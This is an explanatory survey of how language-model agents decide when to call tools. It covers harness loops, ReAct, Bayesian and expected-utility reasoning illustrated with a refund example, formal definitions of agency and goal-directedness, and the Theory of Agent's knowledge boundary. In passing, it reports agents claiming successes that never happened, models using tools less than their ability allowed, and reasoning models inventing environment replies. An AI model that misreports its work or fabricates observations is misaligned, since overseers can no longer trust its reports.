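# How language-model agents should decide when to use tools, and what they can be said to know

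## What a tool-using language model is and what it has to decide

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and read their results before continuing. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are familiar examples. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a company database, a program that runs code, or a form that sends a question to a person. At each step, the agent has to choose whether to reason further, look something up, ask someone, or act. Researchers have tried to develop a theory of this choice, drawing on decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain) and epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief).

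### The model, the harness and the loop

A language model predicts text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the function again, until the reply is complete. The text that goes in at each step is the model's context. It holds the instructions, the model's own earlier output and whatever else the surrounding software has put there. The model can draw only on this context and on what training has left in its parameters.

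To open a database, a function of this kind has to write a request for other software to do it. This request is a tool call, a short structured passage that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as "search" and the words to search for. The software around the model, called the harness, detects the request, runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then continues from the longer text. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own; the developer's code or Anthropic's servers do.

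*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs the cycle. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a reply contains no more calls. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for input and output together, so the harness sometimes has to replace the history with a shorter version. After that, the agent reasons from the shortened history and can recover omitted evidence only by looking it up again.

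So the harness makes many of the decisions. As *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it, the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires a running system to have four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that does not depend on the model following instructions. When people report that "the agent decided to search", the programmer who wrote the harness may have made part of that decision.

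The loop took its best-known early form in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Until then, researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models as separate topics. *ReAct* combined them by taking an agent's usual set of actions, such as "search", "look up" and "finish", and adding every possible piece of text to it. A piece of text chosen as an action, called a "thought", changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it stays in the context and can guide the next step. The agent then repeats a cycle of thought, action and observation.

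They tested this on PaLM-540B, a Google model, prompting it with a few worked examples rather than training it further. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the best ReAct run finished 71% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the best run without thoughts. On FEVER, where the model has to check factual claims, ReAct with access to Wikipedia scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on several Wikipedia passages, ReAct did worse than reasoning alone, scoring 27.4% compared with 29.4%. Useless search results accounted for 23% of the ReAct failures they read on that test.

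Yao and colleagues therefore also tried a rule for when to search Wikipedia. The model first answered a question several times by reasoning alone, and it searched only if no answer got at least half the votes. This rule scored 64.6% on FEVER, compared with 60.4% for voting without search, but it gained less than one point over voting on HotpotQA. The rule is crude, but it treats disagreement among the model's answers as a sign that it needs outside information.

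*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct's gains on tasks like ALFWorld came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, and that interleaving thoughts and actions contributed little. Even swapping in synonyms could make the method perform worse. This is a serious objection to a prompting technique, but it matters less for the loop itself, which is still used, because developers now train models to call tools. Anthropic, for example, reports that it has optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own standard tools.

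### A refund, and the arithmetic for deciding it

Predicting well is different from deciding well, and *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) builds its whole case on that difference. A language model estimates what is likely, while an agent has to choose which tool to call, which expert to consult, how much to spend, when to stop, and when to ask the user what they meant. Those choices depend both on what is likely and on how bad each mistake would be.

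Take an invented case. A shop's agent must grant or refuse a refund. Given what is in its context, the probability that the customer is eligible is 0.7. The shop has put numbers on the four ways this can end:

| | Customer is eligible | Customer is not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Grant the refund | +10 | −30 |
| Refuse the refund | −10 | 0 |

The agent can gather information before it chooses. Suppose it can search a record that is right 90% of the time or consult a second language model that is right 70% of the time, and that each is as accurate for eligible customers as for ineligible ones. It can also ask the customer, but then it must decide how far to trust the reply.

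The 0.7 is a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who is 80% confident of a claim as having a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in it. Credences in possibilities that exclude each other and cover every case must add up to 1, so the agent's credence that the customer is *not* eligible is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Philosophers call this requirement coherence, and one argument for it uses bets. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and will pay for bets accordingly. They pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so they spend $105 to get $100 whether or not the claim is true.

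Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 0.7 against 0.3 is 7:3. LessWrong's *Bayes' rule* states that prior odds times the likelihood ratio give posterior odds. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses the example of a medical test. For every sick patient there are four healthy ones, and the test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a ratio of 3:1. After a positive result the odds are (1:4) × (3:1) = 3:4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%, so the patient is still more likely healthy than sick. An agent that reads "this source is 90% accurate" and concludes "so this is 90% likely to be true" makes the mistake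 of leaving out the prior odds.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. The standard advice is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities are instead 4 for carrying it, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. An instruction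 such as "a wrongful refund is worse than a wrongful refusal" is therefore not enough for the refund agent to decide what to do, because it doesn't specify how much worse. With actual numbers, the agent can also calculate what a search would be worth, which decision theorists call the value of information, before making it.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), which covers rivals to expected utility theory, calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It lists four challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that nobody can compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are probably the most pressing for a shop's software, where an honest estimate of 0.7 may mean anything from 0.5 to 0.9.

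All of this arithmetic starts from the agent's estimate of 0.7, so an error in that estimate carries through to the result. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an agent gives each of 100 customers a 0.7 probability of being eligible, about 70 of them should be. If only 50 are, the agent is overconfident. But good calibration isn't enough. In a shop where 70% of customers are eligible, an agent that answers 0.7 every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't distinguish eligible customers from ineligible ones.

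It is also not obvious where the agent should get such a number. The model produces probabilities, but they are probabilities of next tokens. Papamarkou and colleagues point out that these can be sharply peaked while the system remains uncertain about the fact that matters for the task, and that the reverse can also happen. For example, a model may assign a very high probability to the ending of a stock phrase in a refund letter and still be highly uncertain whether this customer should get that letter.

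### What a theory would have to answer

In *Toward a Theory of Agents as Tool-Use Decision-Makers*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask what defines an agent, how it should make decisions, and what objectives should guide its behavior. Their answer, the Theory of Agent, treats reasoning and tool calls as two ways of getting knowledge. In the refund case, the objective is stipulated in the table of payoffs. Most deployed agents have no such table, only an instruction in ordinary language and whatever their training rewarded.

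One way to evaluate an agent is to run it on a few thousand tasks and count how many it gets right. De Macedo describes agents that run into an obstacle and report a success that never happened, so somebody has to check the actual state of the world rather than rely on the agent's closing message. Wang and colleagues argue that even a correct answer is not enough to show good judgment about tools, because an agent can reach it while making unnecessary calls.

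Suppose the customer in the refund case is eligible and three agents grant the refund. The first checks nothing. The second searches the record, and the third searches the record, consults the second model, questions the customer and then searches the same record again. All three score +10 before deducting anything for the calls. An agent can also decide sensibly and be unlucky. The record is wrong one time in ten, so an agent that checks and follows it will sometimes refund an ineligible customer and lose 30.

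Over thousands of customers the luck averages out, and a high score then reflects how the agent decides, but only for that mix of customers. An agent that grants every request is right in 70% of cases if 70% of customers are eligible. If word gets around and the eligible share falls to 40%, the same agent is right in only 40% of cases. An agent that searches when it is unsure has at least a chance of noticing the change.

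There is also some direct evidence that models reach right answers on bad grounds. Yao and colleagues read the reasoning behind 50 correct HotpotQA answers that PaLM reached by reasoning alone, and 50 that it reached by also using Wikipedia. Seven answers in the first set (14%) and three in the second (6%) rested on made-up facts or faulty reasoning. Scoring only the final answers would have counted all ten as successes. The counts are small and the model dates from 2022, so the exact rates mean little for today's agents.

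## Deciding whether the system counts as an agent

The word "agent" means different things in law and computer science, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the legal definition, in which a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software doesn't agree to anything, so a shop's refund program is not an agent in this sense, however capable it is. Computer scientists have never settled on a definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites Wooldridge and Jennings, who doubted in 1995 that a single definition would win general acceptance. They described a "weak" notion, which covers anything that runs by itself, deals with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes initiative, and a stronger one that adds knowledge,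 belief, intention and obligation.

Newer definitions are more exact, and some come with formulas. Four systems show how far apart they are:

- a thermostat that switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough;
- a bare language model, which receives the text of a refund request and writes one reply;
- the same model in a tool loop, as in the refund case;
- a fixed script that always searches the record, pastes the result into a prompt, asks the model for "grant" or "refuse", and carries out the answer.

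### What each definition requires

One approach is to define an agent by its parts. In the 2026 version of their Theory of Agent, Wang and colleagues call a system an agent if it coordinates two kinds of tools toward a goal. "Internal cognitive tools", such as reasoning and reflection, rework information the system already has, while "external physical tools" bring in new information or change something outside the system.

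Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, requires an agent to have four components: a goal, a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, an interface to an environment, and a policy generator. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent has to produce its course of action while it runs. Foster summarizes the distinction as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." The definition deliberately excludes a language model without memory, a robot on a preset path, and a Kubernetes operator, which is a program that keeps a cluster of computers in a required state by applying corrections a developer wrote in advance. Older planning software worked out its own plans, but engineers first had to tell it what each action would do. A language-model agent often has to find out as it goes what a tool does and whether it can undo the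 result. Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generation.

Another approach ignores the parts and looks at behavior. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may treat a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a calculation. They take a large set of "device" hypotheses, each a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, and a set of "agent" hypotheses, each a goal that the system pursues with occasional mistakes. Every hypothesis assigns some probability to the actions the system actually took. Let D be the average of those probabilities over the device rules, weighted by how plausible each rule was beforehand, and let A be the same average over the goals. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

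P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D).

One test used a triangle moving through a small grid with four colored balloons. As an agent, the triangle could have any of the balloons as its goal. As a device, it could follow only rules based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about 4 in a billion. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability was 99.9%. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach.

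MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it is after something than by guessing at random. Since a system may pursue a goal badly, they consider every level of skill, and for each level they take the policy that reaches it while staying as random as possible. For a single choice, that policy is

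p(action | situation) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action),

where β = 0 means choosing at random and a very large β means always choosing the best action. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(action taken) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions. For a system that makes several choices, the bracketed terms add up.

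"Measuring Goal-Directedness" gives the example of a mouse with cheese on its left or its right. Suppose the mouse walks toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy does the same, so the average log probability of the mouse's choices under that policy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, and the difference, 0.19, is the mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A mouse that always walks toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that always walks away also scores 0.69, because the score reflects how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Multiplying all the utilities by ten does not change the score, and the score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect.

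Both measures depend only on what a system happens to do. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, think this counts too many things as agents. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe fits the description "it wants to stop the water" very well, but it would not change its behavior if the pipe were wider. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

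They state this with interventions, in which an experimenter sets part of the world to a chosen value, written "do". Let R be the system's rule for choosing, and let M be the way some outcome depends on what happens before it. The system's rule responds to M if, with everything else held fixed,

P(R | do(M = m)) ≠ P(R | do(M = m′))

for some pair of settings m and m′. Two further checks establish whether the system adapts for the sake of that outcome. The response must remain when the experimenter cuts off everything the outcome leads to, which shows that the system values the outcome for itself. And it must disappear when the experimenter cuts off everything the action leads to, since there is then nothing to adapt for. In their version of the mouse example, the floor is icy. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.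 Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, going right gets it with probability 0.3, and a mouse that knows this will go left. The mouse also adapts to how slippery the ice is, but only while its position affects whether it eats. So the cheese is its goal and its position is only a means.

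The later MEG paper, which MacDermott and Everitt of *Discovering Agents* wrote with other colleagues, argued that this definition's test depends on how the modeler labels the variables. The test finds an agent in a causal model where some variables are labeled "mechanism", but none in essentially the same model without those labels. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree and propose measuring it separately from intelligence, on three scales. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, independent operation is how far it gets without asking a person, and goal persistence is whether it tries other ways when one fails. They would measure each from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and adjust it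 with an "agency slider" that adds a suitable vector to those activations. They have not yet tested this proposal in experiments.

### Where the verdicts differ

Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. discuss the thermostat, and Foster rules out the bare language model as an agent. The other entries below come from applying their definitions, and several are arguable.

| Test | Thermostat | Bare model | Model in a tool loop | Fixed script |
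|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates reasoning and outside tools toward a goal | No | No | Yes | Arguably |
| Generates its course of action as it runs, with a goal and a memory | No | No | Yes, if its memory lasts | No |
| A goal explains its behavior better than a reaction rule | Borderline | Probably | Probably | In part |
| A utility function predicts its choices | Fully | Depends on the outcome chosen | To some degree | Same as the loop, if it makes the same choices |
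| Would act differently if its actions had other effects | No | Only if the prompt describes the change | If it sees the change and adapts | No |
| Keeps its preferences, works alone, persists | Not designed for it | Low | Can be high | Works alone but never adapts |

The thermostat gets the most contradictory results. Orseau and colleagues put it on a "knife edge" because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. It has the maximum MEG, 0.69 per choice, the same as the perfect mouse, because it picks the better of two options every time. But it fails the causal test, because if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in a cold room. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process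 that created it* is an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished policy is frozen and generally does not.

A language model's parameters are frozen too, but it can respond to what it reads. Suppose a software update at the shop accidentally swaps two functions, so that "grant" now refuses the refund. The model in the loop receives confirmation that the refund was refused, and may notice and correct the mistake. The script never reads the confirmation, so it carries on. This seems to be the most useful difference between the model and the script, and MEG would not detect it on an ordinary day, when both make the same choices. A loop isn't sufficient, though, because a model that reads the confirmation and repeats the same call is no better than the thermostat with the cooler.

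Whether the bare model counts as an agent depends largely on what the observer looks at. Orseau and colleagues note that the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its list of weights. "It is trying to answer the question" is a similarly good summary of a language model. However, MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on the text it produces, because any deterministic system looks perfectly directed at its own actions if there are enough utility functions to choose from. If the model is scored instead on whether the customer gets the money, and nobody acts on its reply, its score is zero.

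The loop may also fail Foster's requirement of a lasting memory, meaning state that persists across interactions. An agent that starts afresh with every customer remembers only the current case, and Foster does not specify whether several tool calls within one case are enough.

### The model, the harness or the whole

Foster treats the language model as one component of an agent. The model supplies the reasoning, and the harness supplies the memory and the interface. On this view, a developer can turn an agent into a non-agent by deleting its memory, without changing the model.

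Kenton and colleagues use an example from reinforcement learning to show that the number of agents in a system can depend on how much detail the description includes. In an "actor-critic" system, a critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed diagram shows two agents with different goals: the actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is to make its ratings match the real reward. A coarse diagram shows a single agent whose goal is reward. Both diagrams are accurate. A detailed diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would be wrong, because it would imply that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward.

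For most purposes, the better candidate for the agent is the whole system, made up of the model, the harness and whatever the context holds. In a refund system, for example, the model only writes text and the harness only runs functions, so neither may seem to be trying to give out refunds, but the combined system may behave exactly as if it were.

The causal test is more precise when applied to one choice at a time. If the harness forces a search at the start of every case, raising the price of a search tenfold changes nothing until a programmer rewrites the harness, so that choice depends on the harness and the programmer. If the model then decides whether to question the customer, and decides differently when its instructions say that customers dislike questions, that choice depends on the model. Persistence can come from the harness or the model. A harness that restarts a failed task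 five times makes the system persistent even if the model gives up easily, and the sliders that Boddy and Joseph propose would miss this because they measure only the model.

### Whether a goal depends on who is looking

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, and whoever built that model has already decided what counts as a goal.

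Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases target MEG directly. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing it as any other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so every policy is again equally good. These cases do little to weaken MEG. When all policies do equally well, MEG is zero, a sensible score for behavior that gives no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available there, so every behavior is equally directed at the cheese. That is true, but it is a reason to read zero as "no evidence" rather than "no goal", and MacDermott and colleagues themselves say that their score measures evidence.

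It is harder to decide how specifically to describe the system's goal. A mouse crossing a grid to reach cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and each goal predicts the same path. Likewise, a refund agent might aim for the correct decision or for a closed ticket, and the two goals usually call for the same actions. Another difficulty arises when two mice move at the same moment, each trying to anticipate the other. The causal graph then contains a loop, and the work needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Shops face this problem too, because customers learn what their refund agent accepts.

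They also tested whether goals can be found by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, because a goal might be unreadable in the weights but detectable in the activations while the model works on a task.

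Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this. They call their result a subjective probability, and one of their experiments shows why. The triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. An observer who assumed that agents never change goals would have judged it a device, while one who allowed for such changes would have judged it almost certainly an agent from the same behavior.

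Rajcic and Søgaard discuss the more practical reply that the measures are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory. They are willing to accept it, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. This seems about right. The result depends on the observer but is not arbitrary, because two people who agree on the outcomes and the rival hypotheses will calculate the same score, and their predictions can turn out wrong. The objection does rule out saying that a system "is goal-directed" without naming a goal or considering an alternative. Experiments can also separate some goals that look alike. For example, researchers can test whether the refund agent's goal is correct decisions or closed tickets by giving it a case in which it can close the ticket without deciding anything.

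### Testing language models for goal-directedness

A clumsy mouse gets a low MEG however much it wants the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used the abilities it has:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result).

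Suppose a model has to build tall towers. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and its abilities would allow 17 cm, then its goal-directedness (GD) is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if its towers are as tall as its abilities allow.

In the simulated world, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure a block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. To find out what was achievable, the researchers first had each model estimate the height of a single block, with nothing else to do, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while some actions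 went wrong at random, and to do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers ran eight models 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

On the tasks that required measuring, most models performed below their ability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short of full goal-directedness by so little that the gap may have been due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built poor towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. Goal-directedness also differed from ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were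 nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models on the larger building task.

Since a measurement here is a tool call that gathers information, this is direct evidence that models can be capable of looking something up and still not do it enough. It doesn't show why, but Everitt and colleagues mention that training may have taught the models to keep their output short and finish on time, an aim that would compete with careful measuring. They also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. All eight models are now far behind the best, so the pattern may not hold for current agents.

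Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both behavior and activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square, one step at a time and with the whole grid in view. They ran 10 attempts on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It did so every time in open grids and 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, so a bias toward one direction does not explain the model's performance.

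The model was less reliable around objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned this association in training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

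They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from the model's activations. One probe reconstructed a blurry map of the grid, with about 70% of the squares right. They used this map to check whether each wrong move would have been right if the grid had matched it. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Another probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before and 25% for guessing. Predictions of longer plans were much worse. The best probe got all of the next five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, though guessing would succeed in just 0.1%.

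These results partly answer Rajcic and Søgaard, because the researchers judged the model by something closer to its own picture of the world than to theirs. But they still chose what the probes should look for, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. When Arghal and colleagues altered activations at single layers, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, at particular places in the text. The model could also see the whole grid, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it would look things up when it should. Nobody changed what the moves did, either. A more direct test of the causal definition would be to make "left" move the model to the right and see whether it adapts.

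### Which definition to use

A goal that fits a system's behavior is enough to predict the system under familiar conditions. The thermostat's perfect score is not a problem here, because "it will keep the room near the set temperature" is a good forecast. A shop about to change its payment software also needs to know what the system will do when its actions stop having their usual effects, and only the causal test addresses that.

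A list of parts is more useful to developers because it shows them what to build and restrict. Foster's components raise practical questions, such as whether a web page the agent reads may change its goal. Wang and colleagues' definition emphasizes the choice between reasoning and calling a tool, which they try to formalize in the rest of their theory.

These definitions don't determine who is responsible when a refund goes wrong. A program that passed every test in the table would still not be an agent in law, because it could not consent to anything. Similarly, Foster leaves authority out of the definition because being able to issue a refund is different from being allowed to, and permission comes from the agent's relationship to a principal. Looking at one choice at a time is more helpful for assigning responsibility. If the harness issued the refund because of a programmer's rule, for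 example, the model's goals are irrelevant.

Regulators have reason to treat agency as a matter of degree. If the law applied only to "agents", a company might escape it by fixing the order of two steps in a script. Boddy and Joseph suggest mandatory tests before release, limits that depend on the field of use, insurance premiums that rise with measured agency, and an absolute ceiling on agency. These proposals all depend on a measurement that nobody has yet shown to work. Because the harness can add persistence, a regulator would also have to test the finished product as well as the model.

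## Setting out the choice between reasoning and calling a tool

Wang and colleagues define an agent by the two kinds of tools it coordinates, and their Theory of Agent tries to work out when it should use each kind. The first version of the theory came out in June 2025. The second, *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary* (2026), is a position paper accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

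### What the revision changed

In the 2025 version, reasoning and acting are equivalent tools for getting knowledge. A model that needs the boiling point of ethanol can recall it or look it up, and it gets the same fact either way. The theory's knowledge boundary separates what the model knows from what it doesn't, and its decision boundary separates the questions the model answers by itself from those it uses a tool to answer. Wang and colleagues held that the two should coincide, because a model that uses tools too little makes things up, and one that uses them too much wastes time and money looking up facts it already knows. The knowledge boundary barely moves after pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text), so developers have to move the decision boundary to match it.

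The revision drops the word "equivalent". Reasoning and acting are now "co-equal" only in the sense that each is justified to the extent that it reduces uncertainty. The boundary separates tasks instead of pieces of knowledge, so it also covers skills such as long multiplication. The agent cannot observe this boundary and has to estimate which side of it a task falls on. The 2025 paper described external tools as ways to acquire knowledge. The revision adds that they may also change the state of the world, which causes problems.

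The advice also became stricter. Wang and colleagues originally presented matching the two boundaries as the most efficient route to correct answers. In the revision, they consider an external call justified only if reasoning alone would not be enough, partly because they believe that an agent stops improving at tasks it could do itself but delegates.

### Which tasks need a tool

The revised theory begins with two sets of tasks. A model's internal task set, Q_int, contains every task it can complete reliably by reasoning alone. The world task set, Q_world, contains every task that is solvable in principle with the right outside interaction. The second set includes the first, and whatever is left over needs a tool:

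Q_ext = Q_world − Q_int.

The knowledge boundary separates Q_int from Q_ext, and a tool call is "epistemically necessary" when the task lies beyond that boundary. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes test tasks on both sides of the boundary. The easy tasks require widely known facts, such as the capital of France. The hard tasks concern fictional entities and invented events that no training data could contain, so the model has to consult the tool.

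Which tasks need a tool depends on the model. Suppose a shop uses two models. Both can add three prices, but only the larger one can reliably total a forty-line invoice. Wang and colleagues use Q_min for the tasks that every model in a group can do without tools, and Q_max for the tasks that at least one can. Adding three prices is in both sets, while totalling the invoice is only in Q_max. Finding out whether a parcel arrived this morning is outside Q_max, so both models need a tool for it. A rule that sends every invoice to a calculator suits the smaller model but makes the larger one call a tool it doesn't need.

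In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this boundary for four small models. They gave each model 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions ten times without tools, and counted a problem as needing a tool if the model got it wrong even once. The share of arithmetic problems that needed a calculator was 14% for Qwen3-8B, 21% for Qwen3-4B, 41% for Llama-3.1-8B and 52% for Llama-3.2-3B. The shares for factual questions were closer, from 26% to 31%, but the models failed on different questions.

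These percentages depend on what "reliably" means, which the definition of Q_int doesn't specify. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get it right in all ten runs only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), so the problem may or may not count as internal. It usually would if the rule required one correct run, and almost never would if it required a hundred. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) uses nearly the opposite standard, counting a question as within the model's ability if the model answers it correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. A question that a model gets right half the time would almost certainly meet that standard, but would have only about a 0.1% chance of counting as internal under the ten-run rule that Cheng and colleagues use.

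Both standards are valid, since one measures what a model could do on its luckiest attempt and the other measures what a user could rely on. Whether a tool is "necessary" therefore depends on how much reliability someone wants, which should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

Whole tasks are also rather large units. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) adds a third category for tasks that mix reasoning and tool use. The refund case belongs there, because the agent has to look up the purchase and then apply the shop's policy to it. Before the lookup, the agent cannot complete the task by reasoning alone, so the condition for calling a tool is met. But the condition does not identify which call to make, and calling a calculator would not help an agent that is missing the purchase date.

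### Estimating which side a task is on

Since the agent cannot see Q_int, it needs an estimate. Wang and colleagues define the solvability estimate at step t as

p_t = the probability of completing the task, given the model, the context at step t, and no further external calls.

They then add a threshold α between 0 and 1. A simple policy is to keep reasoning when p_t ≥ α and to call a tool when p_t < α.

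In the refund case, the agent's credence that the customer is eligible is 0.7. Without a tool, its best guess is "eligible", which will be right with probability 0.7, so p_t = 0.7. (If its credence were 0.3, it would guess "not eligible" and p_t would again be 0.7.) An agent with α = 0.9 will search the record, and one with α = 0.6 will decide immediately. The two agents have the same knowledge and differ only in the confidence they require before deciding. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to risk tolerance, a preference for efficiency, or the constraints of a particular deployment.

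Suppose the first agent searches the record, which is right 90% of the time. If the record shows that the customer is eligible, Bayes' rule turns odds of 7:3 into (7:3) × (9:1) = 21:1. p_t rises to about 0.95, which is above the threshold, so the agent stops. If the record shows the opposite, the odds become (7:3) × (1:9) = 7:27. The agent's best guess is now "not eligible", with p_t at 27/34, or 0.79, which is below the threshold, so it keeps looking.

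In both cases the estimate went up. Wang and colleagues propose that, in general, a larger context tends to increase solvability, provided the addition is "relevant and non-degrading". Suppose the agent instead consults the second language model, which is right 70% of the time, and it answers "not eligible". The odds become (7:3) × (3:7) = 1:1, and p_t falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The answer was relevant, and the agent handled it correctly by becoming less sure. If "non-degrading" rules out cases like this, the proposition is circular, because it excludes any context that lowers the estimate.

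If an agent follows Bayes' rule, consulting a tool never lowers its chance of guessing right, averaged over the answers it might get. Searching the record raises this average from 0.7 to 0.9. Consulting the second model leaves it at 0.7, because neither possible answer would give the agent good reason to change its guess.

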